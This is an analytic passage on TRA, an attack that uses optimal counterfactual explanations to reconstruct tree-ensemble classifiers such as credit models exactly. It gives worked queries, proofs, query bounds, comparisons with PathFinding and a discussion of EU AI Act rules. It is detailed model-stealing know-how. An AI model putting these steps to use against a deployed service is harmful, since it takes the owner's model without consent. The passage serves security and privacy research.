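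The attacker first queries the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), which has label A. The counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the nearest point with label B, because the other threshold is twice as far away. The attacker cuts the square at $x_2=0.4$ and labels the upper part A and the lower part B. This surrogate is wrong only in the upper right corner, a rectangle of 0.3 by 0.6, so its uniform fidelity is 0.82 after one query. With the label but no counterfactual, the attacker could only have guessed A everywhere, which is right on 42% of the square.

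Suppose the attacker takes the upper part next. Its centre, (0.5, 0.7), also has label A, and the nearest point labelled B there lies just past $x_1=0.7$. After this second cut, the surrogate matches the target everywhere. The attacker can't know this yet, having seen only one or two labelled points in each of the three regions, any of which could still contain another boundary.

| Query | Region | Centre | Label | Counterfactual | Uniform fidelity | Total area closed |
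|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole square | (0.5, 0.5) | A | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 | $x_2>0.4$ | (0.5, 0.7) | A | Just past (0.7, 0.7) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | $x_2\le 0.4$ | (0.5, 0.2) | B | None | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4 | $x_2>0.4$, $x_1\le 0.7$ | (0.35, 0.7) | A | None | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 5 | $x_2>0.4$, $x_1>0.7$ | (0.85, 0.7) | B | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Queries 3 to 5 close regions with areas of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18. The copy is already perfect, so these queries don't change any label, but they let the attacker confirm that it is. If the attacker had taken the lower part second, fidelity would have stayed at 0.82 for one more query.

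### Why the surrogate is always a tree, and in the end the right one

The cuts form a decision tree. Each cut is a test on one feature, and the regions, whether open or closed, are the leaves. The tree starts as a single leaf, and every cut replaces one leaf with a test and two new leaves that together cover the same inputs. After any number of cuts, each input therefore reaches exactly one labeled leaf. If access ends between two queries, the attacker has a complete classifier, although some of its labels may rest on a single observed point.

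A region leaves the queue only when the attacker closes it or cuts it into pieces, which go back in the queue. When the queue is empty, every leaf must therefore be closed. Let $x$ be any input, and let $c$ be the centre of the leaf containing it. The surrogate gives $x$ the label $f(c)$. The oracle has reported that every input in this leaf has the label $f(c)$, so $f(x)=f(c)$ as well. The surrogate therefore agrees with the target on every input, which makes them functionally equivalent. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, treats TRA as part of a shift from approximate to exact extraction.

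This proof requires the oracle to be right whenever it reports that there is no counterfactual. The proof holds even if the counterfactuals are far from the centre, but their position affects whether the queue ever becomes empty. Suppose the oracle had answered the first query with (0.5, 0.2) instead of (0.5, 0.4). The attacker would have cut the square at 0.2 and left a strip of B, between 0.2 and 0.4, in a region labelled A. If each later counterfactual landed halfway across what remained of the strip, the strip would get thinner but never disappear, and the attack would never finish.

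### Globally and locally optimal counterfactuals

A counterfactual $x'$ for the query $x$ in region $\mathcal E$ is *globally optimal* if no other counterfactual in the region is closer:

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,z)\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal E \text{ with } f(z)\ne f(x).$$

Here $d$ is a distance, such as straight-line distance. The counterfactual is *locally optimal* if the same condition holds for all $z$ within some small distance $\epsilon$ of $x'$, so no small change to $x'$ can bring it closer to the query without restoring the original label.

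The three-tree forest from the first section shows the difference between a globally and a locally optimal counterfactual. It requires an income above 30 for debts up to 60 and above 50 for larger debts. For a refused applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 80, the globally optimal counterfactual is the nearest approved applicant, who has an income just above 30 and a debt of 60, at a distance of $\sqrt{10^2+20^2}\approx 22.4$. An income just above 50 with the same debt of 80 is a locally optimal counterfactual at a distance of 30, because lowering the income slightly results in a refusal and changing the debt only increases the distance from the refused applicant.

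Locally optimal counterfactuals are enough for TRA. Suppose a counterfactual differs from the query in income, but its income is not at one of the target's split levels. Moving the income slightly towards the query's value would cross no boundary, so the label would stay the same and the counterfactual would be closer to the query. That contradicts local optimality, so every feature that differs must be at a split level. In the forest example, the globally optimal counterfactual reveals two of these levels and the locally optimal one reveals a third. Each cut therefore follows one of the target's thresholds, and each piece contains fewer cells of the target's grid than the region it came from. The grid is finite, so the attack must end.

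If points exactly on the threshold have the same label as the query, there is no closest point with the other label. In the unit-square example, a point with $x_1=0.7$ is still labeled A, and points labeled B can get arbitrarily close to 0.7 without reaching it. A real oracle therefore has to step a small distance past the threshold, and the attacker's cut may be off by that distance. This hardly affects fidelity, but the copy is exact only if no possible input falls in the gap.

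### How OCEAN finds the nearest counterfactual

In most of their experiments, Khouna and colleagues used a solver called OCEAN as the oracle. Parmentier and Vidal designed it to find globally optimal counterfactuals for forests and other tree ensembles (*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, 2021). OCEAN requires every split in every tree as input, so the model's owner runs it and the attacker sees only the result.

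OCEAN treats the search as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are whole numbers and others can take any value in a range. For each node $v$ of each tree $t$, the unknown $y_{tv}$ is 1 if the counterfactual passes through that node and 0 otherwise. The solver then minimises the distance to the query under these conditions:

- The value of $y$ is 1 at the root of each tree, and at every other branching point it equals the sum over the two branches below. The counterfactual therefore follows exactly one path through each tree.
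- One set of feature values must fit all the paths. The solver can't combine a path that requires an income of at most 30 with one that requires an income above 50.
- The wanted label $c^*$ must beat every other label $c$ in the weighted vote. If $w_t$ is the weight of tree $t$ and $p_{tvc}$ is the probability that its leaf $v$ gives to label $c$, then
$$\sum_{t,v} w_t\,p_{tvc^*}\,y_{tv}>\sum_{t,v} w_t\,p_{tvc}\,y_{tv}.$$
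- The counterfactual must satisfy any further limits on its features. A region adds a lower and an upper limit for each feature.

The solver avoids trying every combination of paths by first solving an easier version of the problem, in which the whole-number unknowns may take fractional values. If, for some group of combinations, even this version can't beat the best counterfactual found so far, the solver discards the whole group. When no combinations remain, it has proved that its best counterfactual is the closest or, if it found none, that none exists. With more than two labels, the owner can run the search once for each alternative label and keep the closest result. A region is uniform only if none of the searches finds a counterfactual.

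Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so the solver may be slow on some models. But Parmentier and Vidal solved them in only a few seconds on data with more than fifty features and ensembles of hundreds of trees. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports median run times on ten datasets of 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN and 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for CPCF, a newer solver. Computing time is therefore not much of an obstacle for an owner who wants to offer optimal counterfactuals.

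### Refining a rough counterfactual

Many services would use faster methods that return a counterfactual some way past the boundary. Khouna and colleagues suggest that an attacker could move the counterfactual towards the original query with a *line search*. The attacker repeatedly queries the midpoint between the closest known point with the new label and the farthest known point with the old one, halving the gap each time.

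A search along a single straight line finds a point on the boundary, but that point isn't always locally optimal. In the unit-square example, suppose the service answers the query (0.5, 0.5) with the rough counterfactual (0.7, 0.2). The line between them crosses the boundary at about (0.57, 0.4). This point isn't locally optimal, because moving it sideways to (0.5, 0.4) keeps its label and brings it closer to the query. It also differs from the query in both features, so TRA would cut the square at $x_2=0.4$, which is correct, and at $x_1=0.57$, where the target has no threshold.

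The unnecessary cut uses extra queries but does not make the final copy wrong. To avoid it, the attacker can adjust one feature at a time, moving each as close to the query's value as possible while keeping the new label, and repeat until no feature can move further. Every feature that still differs from the query is then at a real split level. This takes more label queries, perhaps ten for each feature that needs a search.

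### Why labels alone cannot finish the job

An attacker who sees only labels can locate a boundary precisely by repeatedly halving the gap between two points with different labels, but can't show that a region has no boundary. Whatever points the attacker has queried, there is a small box between them that contains none of them, and a target that returns a different label only inside that box would have given the same answers.

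Khouna and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced OCEAN with a simple heuristic oracle. The heuristic searches the region for a training record with a different label. If it finds none, it tries up to 1,000 random points, and if they all have the same label, it reports that there is no counterfactual. If 0.1% of a region has a different label, the chance that 1,000 random points all miss it is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. On one set of US census records, the heuristic missed some counterfactuals, and TRA ended with nearly perfect fidelity instead of an exact copy.

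A mistake of this kind is permanent, because the attacker never returns to a closed region. If the oracle had wrongly reported no counterfactual for the second query in the unit-square example, the attacker would have closed the upper part as A and then the lower part as B. The queue would have been empty after three queries, and the attacker would have believed the copy was exact when its fidelity was only 0.82. A false counterfactual does less harm, since the attacker can check its label with one more query.

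The heuristic shows that TRA doesn't depend on global optimality, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with labels alone. It has access to the target's training data, and its label queries don't seem to count towards the reported totals. For a five-tree forest trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, TRA averaged 74.2 queries with the heuristic and 73.6 with OCEAN. In any complete run, more than half of the queries close a region, and the heuristic needs 1,000 labels to close each one, so counting those labels would bring the total to at least 37,000.

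An attacker can use labels to prove that a region is uniform if there are few enough possible inputs to query them all. COMPAS, as Khouna and colleagues prepared it, has three yes-or-no features and two whole-number features. If each whole-number feature had 50 possible values, there would be $2^3\times 50^2=20{,}000$ possible inputs. Querying every input isn't feasible with continuous features or many columns.

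### PathFinding and leaf identifiers

PathFinding, by Tramèr and colleagues, doesn't need counterfactuals, but the service has to identify the leaf that each input reaches. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in the input space, so if two inputs differ in only one feature and reach the same leaf, no boundary can lie between them. Sharing a label isn't enough to rule out a boundary, since inputs labeled B could lie between two inputs labeled A.

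The attack starts from a random input and changes one feature at a time. For a numerical feature, it tests both ends of the range, and if the leaf changes, it uses binary search to find where. For a categorical feature, it tries each category. This gives all the conditions for the first leaf, as well as inputs that lead to other leaves, which the attack explores in the same way.

In the unit-square example, suppose the target is a tree with three leaves and the attacker wants each threshold to within 0.001. PathFinding takes around 23 queries to describe the first leaf, while a full run of TRA takes five. An attacker who loses access at that point knows where one leaf begins and ends, but has no rule for the rest of the square. This is why Khouna and colleagues don't count PathFinding as an anytime attack. An attacker could assign a default label to the unexplored region or train a surrogate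 on the stored answers, but neither is part of PathFinding.

PathFinding can also fail if different leaves share an identifier. Services rarely return a leaf number, so Tramèr and colleagues identified each leaf by its label and confidence score together. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, explains that a label alone can't identify a leaf because several leaves may have the same label. If two leaves share both a label and a confidence score, the attack can treat them as one leaf and miss the split between them.

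Tramèr and colleagues tested PathFinding on public trees, including these three:

| Tree | Leaves | Different identifiers | Queries | Uniform fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 86.4% |

The attack used few queries on Steak Survey only because it missed some of the leaves. If the service accepts incomplete inputs, a second version of PathFinding can use them to recover the tree from the top down. It starts with an input whose features are all blank, which stops at the root, and then fills in one feature at a time to see which one lets the input go further. This version copied the Steak Survey tree perfectly with 4,013 queries and reduced the number of queries for IRS Tax Patterns to 29,609.

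Neither version works on random forests, because an input reaches a leaf in every tree and the service returns only the combined result. TRA works on them because it uses only the forest's overall decision boundaries.

### Would a real service answer these questions?

TRA's strongest assumption is that the attacker can choose the region. When Khouna and colleagues summarise what an attacker receives, they mention only a label and a locally optimal counterfactual for each query. But their definition of the oracle includes a region, and the algorithm also needs the oracle to report when no counterfactual exists. They tested the attack on models they had trained themselves, not on a commercial service with such an interface.

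A service might have good reasons to offer something similar, because useful advice has to respect limits on what an applicant can change. An applicant can't become younger, for example, and may be able to repay only part of a debt. Parmentier and Vidal built such limits into OCEAN. A form that let applicants set a minimum and a maximum for every feature would give an attacker exactly the regions that TRA needs, and "no change within these limits would alter the decision" would be a sensible reply to an applicant. If the form only let applicants hold a feature fixed or say whether it could go up or down, the attacker could not set both ends of a range.

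If the attacker can't restrict the search to a region, even an oracle that always returns the nearest counterfactual gives much weaker guarantees. Consider the lower region of the unit-square example, where $x_2$ is at most 0.4. Its centre is (0.5, 0.2), and the nearest A anywhere in the square is 0.2 away, just outside the region. The attacker learns that everything within 0.2 of the centre is B, but this disc covers only 31% of the region. More queries would add more discs, but no finite number of discs can fill a region right up to a straight boundary. If the service instead measured distance by the largest change in any single feature, the discs would be squares, and three of them would cover the whole region. In their conference slides, Khouna and colleagues conclude that anyone who can ask for the nearest boundary can reconstruct the entire model, which is too strong unless the attacker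 can also restrict the search to a region.

A region may also contain a counterfactual even when the service reports that none exists. DiCE, a common method for generating counterfactuals, often fails to find one inside a small region, according to Khouna and colleagues, so its failure would not prove that there is none. A provider might also stop a solver after a fixed time and report that it found nothing. Other providers would leave out implausible counterfactuals on purpose, such as an applicant aged 19 with 30 years of work experience. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* finds that, without a plausibility requirement, between 18% and 96% of OCEAN's counterfactuals were plausible across the ten datasets. If the service enforces the requirement, an attacker may close a region in which only implausible inputs have another label. This could reduce uniform fidelity while leaving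 test fidelity almost unchanged.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU transparency rules that Khouna and colleagues have in mind are in Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires providers to offer much less than the interface TRA needs. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, covers only high-risk AI systems. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for *deployers*, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output, and must supply instructions for use. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals or give anyone a right to query the system.

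Article 13 doesn't apply yet either. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

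Article 86 is closer to what an applicant would want. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* lists 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which would cover Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much effect the right has before then. The right also applies to a real decision about a real person, whereas TRA needs answers about many invented applicants, each with a region the attacker chooses.

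## Does the order of exploration matter?

TRA lets the attacker choose which queued region to examine next. The order doesn't matter if the attacker has enough queries to finish, because every order needs the same total. If access ends early, the order can determine how good the surrogate is and how much of it the attacker has confirmed.

### Why every order needs the same total

Khouna and colleagues note that the order doesn't change how the attack divides up the input space. The full argument takes four steps:

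1. Every run starts with the same region, the whole input space.
2. The query for a region consists of its centre and its limits, so it depends on that region alone. If the oracle always answers the same question in the same way, the region's cuts also depend on that region alone.
3. A region that appears in one run therefore appears in every run, and so do its pieces, and their pieces.
4. The attack ends only when the queue is empty, so every run queries each of these regions exactly once.

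An invented example with one feature makes it possible to follow every query. The feature $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and the target's labels alternate A, B, A, B, A, B, with thresholds at 0.03, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60. Five of the regions contain a threshold, and TRA cuts each of them at the threshold closest to its centre:

| Region | Centre | Label of centre | Cut at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | A | 0.60 |
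| 0 to 0.60 | 0.30 | A | 0.20 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.10 | A | 0.08 |
| 0 to 0.08 | 0.04 | B | 0.03 |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.14 | A | 0.15 |

The cuts leave six intervals with one label each, and the attacker needs one more query to close each interval. The total is 11 queries, whichever region the attacker explores first.

### Four orders on the same target

*Breadth-first* exploration takes regions in the order they joined the queue. *Depth-first* exploration splits a region, continues with one of the two pieces (here always the left), and returns to the other only when everything inside the first is closed. *Largest-first* exploration takes the widest open region.

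*Data-weighted* order explores next the region that contains the most real inputs. The attacker needs a sample of realistic inputs, but counting how many fall in each region uses no queries. For the example, suppose 70% of real inputs lie below 0.20, 15% between 0.20 and 0.60, and 15% above 0.60, spread evenly within each range.

After each query, the table gives the uniform fidelity and the *certified share*, which is the share of the input space in regions that the oracle has shown to have a single label.

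| Queries | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Largest-first | Data-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 / 0 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0 |
| 6 | 0.95 / 0.08 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.07 |
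| 7 | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.00 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| 9 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| 11 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

All four orders begin with the same two queries. After the first, the surrogate labels everything up to 0.60 as A and the rest as B. It is wrong only on two narrow strips of B, from 0.03 to 0.08 and from 0.15 to 0.20, which add up to 0.10. The second query adds a cut at 0.20, and everything below it takes the counterfactual's label, B. The surrogate is now right on the two strips of B but wrong on the two strips of A below 0.20, which also add up to 0.10, so fidelity stays at 0.90.

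With the third and fourth queries, an attacker using depth-first order cuts at 0.08 and 0.03. The surrogate is then wrong only between 0.15 and 0.20, so its fidelity is 0.95, but no region is closed. In largest-first order, the attacker uses these two queries on the two wide intervals above 0.20 and finds no counterfactual in either. The surrogate is still wrong on a tenth of the input space, but the attacker now knows that it is right on 80% of the space. In breadth-first order, the attacker closes the interval above 0.60 and then cuts at 0.08.

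When the classifier uses only one feature, no query can increase both how much of the copy is correct and how much of it is confirmed. A cut may correct some labels but confirms none, while closing a region confirms a label that was already right. An attacker who wants the most accurate copy by the time access ends should look for cuts, and one who needs to know which parts of the copy to rely on should close wide regions early.

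If access is equally likely to end after any of the 11 queries, average fidelity is 0.961 for depth-first order and 0.954 for largest-first. The average certified share is 0.19 for depth-first and 0.67 for largest-first. Largest-first order therefore gives the attacker a much larger certified share while lowering fidelity by less than one point.

Depth-first order also owes its good fidelity to luck. If it had always taken the right-hand piece, it would have closed both wide intervals within four queries, for a fidelity of 0.90 and a certified share of 0.80, the same as largest-first. The attacker can't know beforehand which side contains the thresholds, and going deep on the wrong side could be much worse on a bigger target. If 50 thresholds lay below 0.20, depth-first order would use 101 queries there before it looked at anything above 0.20. Until then, it would not find any boundary it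 had missed in the other 80% of the input space.

### Weighting regions by real data

Data-weighted order has the best fidelity in this example and produces a perfect copy after five queries. No order could be faster, since the target has five thresholds and each query finds at most one. The advantage is greater on real inputs. After four queries, test fidelity is 0.895 for data-weighted order, 0.825 for depth-first, 0.72 for breadth-first and 0.65 for largest-first. Largest-first order does so badly because its surrogate's mistakes all lie below 0.20, where most of the real inputs are.

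The invented distribution suits this rule because the real inputs are concentrated in the same range as the thresholds. The same is probably roughly true of real trees, since a training algorithm chooses thresholds that separate training records and is unlikely to place many where there are no records. If 70% of real inputs lay above 0.60 instead, data-weighted order would close that interval with its second query. The attacker would have confirmed the label for 70% of real inputs by that point, but would reach a perfect copy later.

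Largest-first and data-weighted order both rank regions by the most a query there could gain. A query changes or confirms labels only inside the region it examines, so it can raise fidelity or the certified share by at most that region's share of the inputs. This share is measured under the uniform distribution in largest-first order and under the real distribution in data-weighted order. Neither order accounts for how likely the region is to contain a boundary, so an attacker who could estimate this might do better.

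### Why Khouna and colleagues chose breadth-first

Khouna and colleagues use breadth-first order because it seemed to give good surrogates early on in preliminary experiments. They attribute this to breadth-first order spreading the exploration evenly. They don't show the experiments, so it isn't clear which other orders they tried or how large the differences were.

Breadth-first order ranks pieces by number of cuts, not by size. In the example, the piece from 0 to 0.20 is explored before the piece from 0.20 to 0.60, which is twice as wide, because both came from the same cut and the left one joined the queue first. But breadth-first order can't get stuck in one region, as depth-first order can. It has examined both wide intervals by the fifth query, however many thresholds lie below 0.20. That makes it a reasonable default for an attacker who has no data and doesn't know where the boundaries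 are. Khouna and colleagues consider it promising to look for rules that pick the best region first.

### When the order does change the total

The proof fails if answers from one region influence the queries in another. Trees often use the same threshold in several branches, so an attacker might reasonably cut every open region at each newly found threshold without querying the oracle first.

Take the unit-square target from the previous section, which returns A if $x_2$ is above 0.4 and $x_1$ is at most 0.7, and B otherwise. After the first cut at $x_2=0.4$, an attacker who examines the lower part next closes it with one query and needs five in total, as before. An attacker who examines the upper part first learns of the threshold at $x_1=0.7$ and cuts the lower part there too. That cut is unnecessary because the lower part is all B, and closing the lower part now takes two queries instead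 of one, for a total of six.

The proof can also break if the oracle gives different answers to the same query. Two counterfactuals may be equally close to the centre, and a solver may return either. If its choice depends on the problems it solved before, the regions can differ from one order to another. If the oracle instead picks at random, independently each time, the total varies from run to run, but its average doesn't depend on the order. The proof also fails if the owner retrains the target partway through.

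Khouna and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that future work might reorder TRA's queue during the attack to avoid worst cases. This seems to conflict with their own observation that the order doesn't change the total number of queries. If "worst case" means the largest number of queries for an exact copy, reordering the queue of TRA as they define it can't help on any target. They may instead mean a poor surrogate early on, which a better order can prevent. Or they may mean an attack that also shares thresholds between regions. The order would matter then, but the attack would no longer be TRA. They also mention completely different exploration methods, which could lower the total.

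### Competitive analysis

A total of 11 queries is hard to judge on its own, because a target with a thousand regions takes more queries than one with six, whatever the attack. *Competitive analysis* therefore compares an algorithm that has to discover its problem step by step with an optimal one that knows the whole problem from the start.

For an attack $\mathcal A$ and a target $f$, let $Q_{\mathcal A}^f$ be the number of queries the attack needs for an exact copy. Let $Q_{opt}^f$ be the smallest number with which an attacker who already knows $f$ could prove that the copy is right. The attack is *c-competitive* if

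$$Q_{\mathcal A}^f\le c\cdot Q_{opt}^f\quad\text{for every target } f,$$

and the smallest such $c$ is its *competitive ratio*. The ratio can be a constant, or it can grow with the size of the target.

Khouna and colleagues credit competitive analysis to a 1986 paper on computer caches by Karlin and others, but their idea of applying it to extraction came from map exploration, which Deng, Kameda and Papadimitriou studied in 1991. In that problem, a robot must completely map an unknown building while seeing only what is in its line of sight. Competitive analysis compares the distance the robot travels with the length of the shortest route that someone who already had the map could take to check all of it. In model extraction, the input space corresponds to the building and the target's boundaries to its walls. The attacker sees less than the robot does, because a counterfactual shows only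 the nearest boundary instead of everything in view, as a sensor sweep would.

The order in which a robot visits rooms affects how far it must walk, so exploration strategies can differ greatly in their competitive ratios. In *Collective Tree Exploration via Potential Function Method*, Cosson and Massoulié study a team of $k$ agents who must together walk along every edge of an unknown tree. Depth-first search has a competitive ratio of order $k$, and their algorithm reduces it to order $\sqrt k$. For 100 agents, the ratio falls from 100 to 10, up to constant factors. In TRA, by contrast, an attacker needs one query to examine any open region, wherever the previous query was, so the order doesn't affect the total number of queries.

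### The worst case for TRA

The maximum number of queries follows from counting regions. Each cut on a single feature adds one region, so a run that ends with $L$ regions has made $L-1$ cuts. Closing the regions takes another $L$ queries, which gives $2L-1$ in total. A run in which some counterfactuals differ in several features makes several cuts with one query, so it needs fewer. Since all the cuts follow the target's split levels, $L$ can't exceed the number of cells in the target's grid. With $s_i$ split levels on feature $i$, TRA therefore needs at most

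$$2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1)-1$$

queries. In the one-dimensional example this is $2\times 6-1=11$, so there the worst case is also the only case.

The July 2025 version of the paper by Khouna and colleagues also gives a rougher upper bound on the total, of the order of $\prod s_i$, leaving out features without split levels. Khouna and colleagues changed this to $\prod(s_i+1)$ on their conference slides of 31 October 2025. The difference matters for yes-or-no features, which have only one split level each. One dataset in their experiments, on school students' performance, has 13 of these. For a target that used all 13 and nothing else, the July expression equals 1, while the grid has $2^{13}=8{,}192$ cells and the worst case is 16,383 queries. The July bound holds only if the number of features is treated as a constant.

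For a fixed number of split levels, the worst case is largest when the levels are spread evenly over the features. With $n$ split levels and $m$ features, there are at most $(1+n/m)^m$ cells. Twenty levels on one feature give 21 cells, ten levels on each of two features give 121, and one level on each of twenty features gives more than a million.

### A target on which TRA wastes queries

A target with two split levels shows how the waste arises. Suppose the target returns B if $x_2$ is above 0.6. Otherwise it returns A if $x_1$ is at most 0.55 and C if it is higher. TRA first queries the centre of the unit square, which has label A. The nearest boundary is at $x_1=0.55$, so TRA cuts the square there into a left part and a right part. The threshold at $x_2=0.6$ runs through both parts, so TRA has to find it twice. Each part takes one query to cut and two to close its pieces, which brings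 the total to seven queries.

An attacker who happened to query (0.5, 0.59) first would have found the threshold at $x_2=0.6$. Everything above the threshold is B and takes one more query to close, and the rest takes three, for a total of five including the first. So the total for a given target can depend on where in a region the attacker queries, but not on the order in which the attacker explores the regions.

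Could an attacker avoid the worst case by choosing better query points? Khouna and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing them can guarantee this. Their result covers every *pure divide-and-conquer* attack, meaning one that cuts the input space at counterfactuals and then treats each part separately until it finds no more of them. The proof imagines an adversary who decides where the thresholds are during the attack:

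1. The attacker queries some point in the input space.
2. The adversary places a threshold on one feature just beyond that point. All thresholds on the other features are slightly farther away.
3. The counterfactual reveals the nearby threshold, and the attacker cuts there. Both parts still contain all the thresholds on the other features.
4. The adversary does the same in each part, so the attacker has to find the same thresholds again and again.

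With two split levels on different features, this always takes at least seven queries. With more levels, it takes the full $2\prod(s_i+1)-1$, although a tree that tests the features in a better order could be very small.

A real target is trained before the attack begins, so its thresholds can't change in response to queries. This doesn't help TRA, because it always queries the centre and the adversary can therefore predict every query and fix the thresholds in advance. It does make a difference for an attacker who picks points at random. On the target above, a random first query leads to the wasteful cut about 35% of the time, so the average total is about 5.7 instead of 7. Random points may do worse than centres on other targets, but the lower bound doesn't rule out that their average on the worst fixed target is better than TRA's total on its worst target.

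The bound also doesn't cover attacks that share thresholds between regions. On this target, an attacker who cuts every open region at each new threshold needs six queries. The second query finds $x_2=0.6$ in one part, and the attacker cuts the other part there without another query. Four more queries then close the four pieces.

The example depends on having three labels. With only A and B, everything outside the A region would be B, and TRA would need five queries instead of seven. This matters because Khouna and colleagues' experiments all use data with two labels, and a lender who only approves or refuses would also have two. But for larger targets, having only two labels reduces the number of queries only slightly. Suppose each of two features has ten split levels, so the square has eleven rows. Labels alternate along the bottom row, and each of the other ten rows has a single label,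 alternating between A and B from row to row. If the thresholds are placed so that TRA finds all the ones along the bottom row first, it needs 229 queries, compared with 241 with three labels.

### What an all-knowing attacker needs

The competitive ratio is the worst-case number of queries divided by the number an attacker who already knows the target would need. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Khouna and colleagues put the second number at $2n+1$ for a tree that uses each of its $n$ split levels once, which is the most favourable case. They count one query to discover each split level and one to verify each of the $n+1$ leaves. For two split levels, the worst case is seven queries and the informed attacker needs five, so the ratio is $7/5$.

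On the October slides, Khouna and colleagues divide by $n+1$ instead:

$$C=\frac{2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1)-1}{n+1}.$$

They give no reason for the change there, but it is probably because an attacker who already knows the target has nothing to discover. That attacker can simply send each leaf's region to the oracle, and $n+1$ answers of "no counterfactual" prove that the copy is right. On the three-label target this takes three queries, one for each region, so the ratio becomes $7/3$.

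The one-dimensional example also supports the smaller number. An attacker who knew all five thresholds could finish in six queries, one for each interval. Fewer wouldn't be enough, because no single answer can show that two intervals with different labels are both uniform. The July formula gives a ratio of $11/11=1$ for this target, which would mean that knowing the target in advance doesn't reduce the number of queries. The October formula gives $11/6$, or about 1.8.

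The following table shows both ratios for targets with 20 split levels, spread evenly over different numbers of features.

| Features | Worst-case queries | Divided by $2n+1=41$ | Divided by $n+1=21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 241 | 5.9 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 2,591 | 63 | 123 |
| 10 | 118,097 | 2,880 | 5,624 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 51,150 | 99,864 |

The correction nearly doubles the ratio of TRA's queries to those an all-knowing attacker needs, but changes little else. With a single feature, the ratio stays below 2. With two features, it grows in proportion to the number of split levels, and for a fixed number of levels per feature, it grows exponentially with the number of features.

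Real targets seem to be much easier than this. A target with three yes-or-no features and two others with five split levels each has a worst case of 575 queries. The five-tree COMPAS forest from the previous section has the same kinds of features and probably more split levels, but took only about 74 queries.

The competitive ratio is also based only on the number of queries needed for a complete and proven copy, so it can understate how well an attack works for an attacker who may be cut off. On the three-label target, TRA in breadth-first order has a uniform fidelity of 0.60 after one query, 0.82 after two and 1.00 after three. The other four queries only confirm the labels. With the luckier first query at (0.5, 0.59), fidelity is 0.73 after one query and 1.00 after two. The unlucky start adds two queries to the total but delays the perfect surrogate by only one.

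## What is guaranteed about an unfinished surrogate?

An attacker who loses access partway through can't measure the surrogate's fidelity, because that would take more labels from the target. Some of the answers already collected prove that the surrogate agrees with the target on particular inputs, and how many inputs the proof covers depends on what the attacker can assume about the target.

Khouna and colleagues prove that a finished run of TRA gives an exact copy, and they measure unfinished runs by experiment. The bounds below for interrupted runs are newly derived from the definition of the algorithm.

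### Closed regions

Let $C_q$ be the part of the input space that TRA has closed after $q$ queries. The certified share under a distribution $D$ is the weight of that part:

$$c_D(q)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in C_q].$$

The surrogate's fidelity is at least this large, $F_D(q)\ge c_D(q)$, because the surrogate is right on every input in a closed region, for the same reason that a finished copy is exact. Adding the open regions $R$, with their provisional labels $\ell_R$, gives the exact fidelity:

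$$F_D(q)=c_D(q)+\sum_{R\ \text{open}}\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[x\in R,\ f(x)=\ell_R\big].$$

The sum can't be negative, but without further assumptions the attacker can't show that it is positive. In the unit-square example, after the first query, the surrogate returns A above $x_2=0.4$ and B below, and the attacker has seen one A point and one B point. A target could agree with the surrogate only in tiny boxes around those two points and return the opposite label everywhere else. A locally optimal oracle could have given the same answer for this target, and the surrogate would be wrong almost everywhere.

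Real trees rarely look like that, so an attacker may reasonably expect most provisional labels to be right. In the actual example, fidelity was 0.82 after one query and 1.00 after two, while the certified share was still zero.

The certified share never falls during a run, because closed regions stay closed. Fidelity can fall, since a new cut may replace a mostly correct label with a mostly wrong one. The certified share is guaranteed to be a lower bound on fidelity only if the oracle's answers are correct. If the oracle wrongly reports even once that no counterfactual exists, the certified share may be higher than the fidelity.

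### What the nearest counterfactual proves

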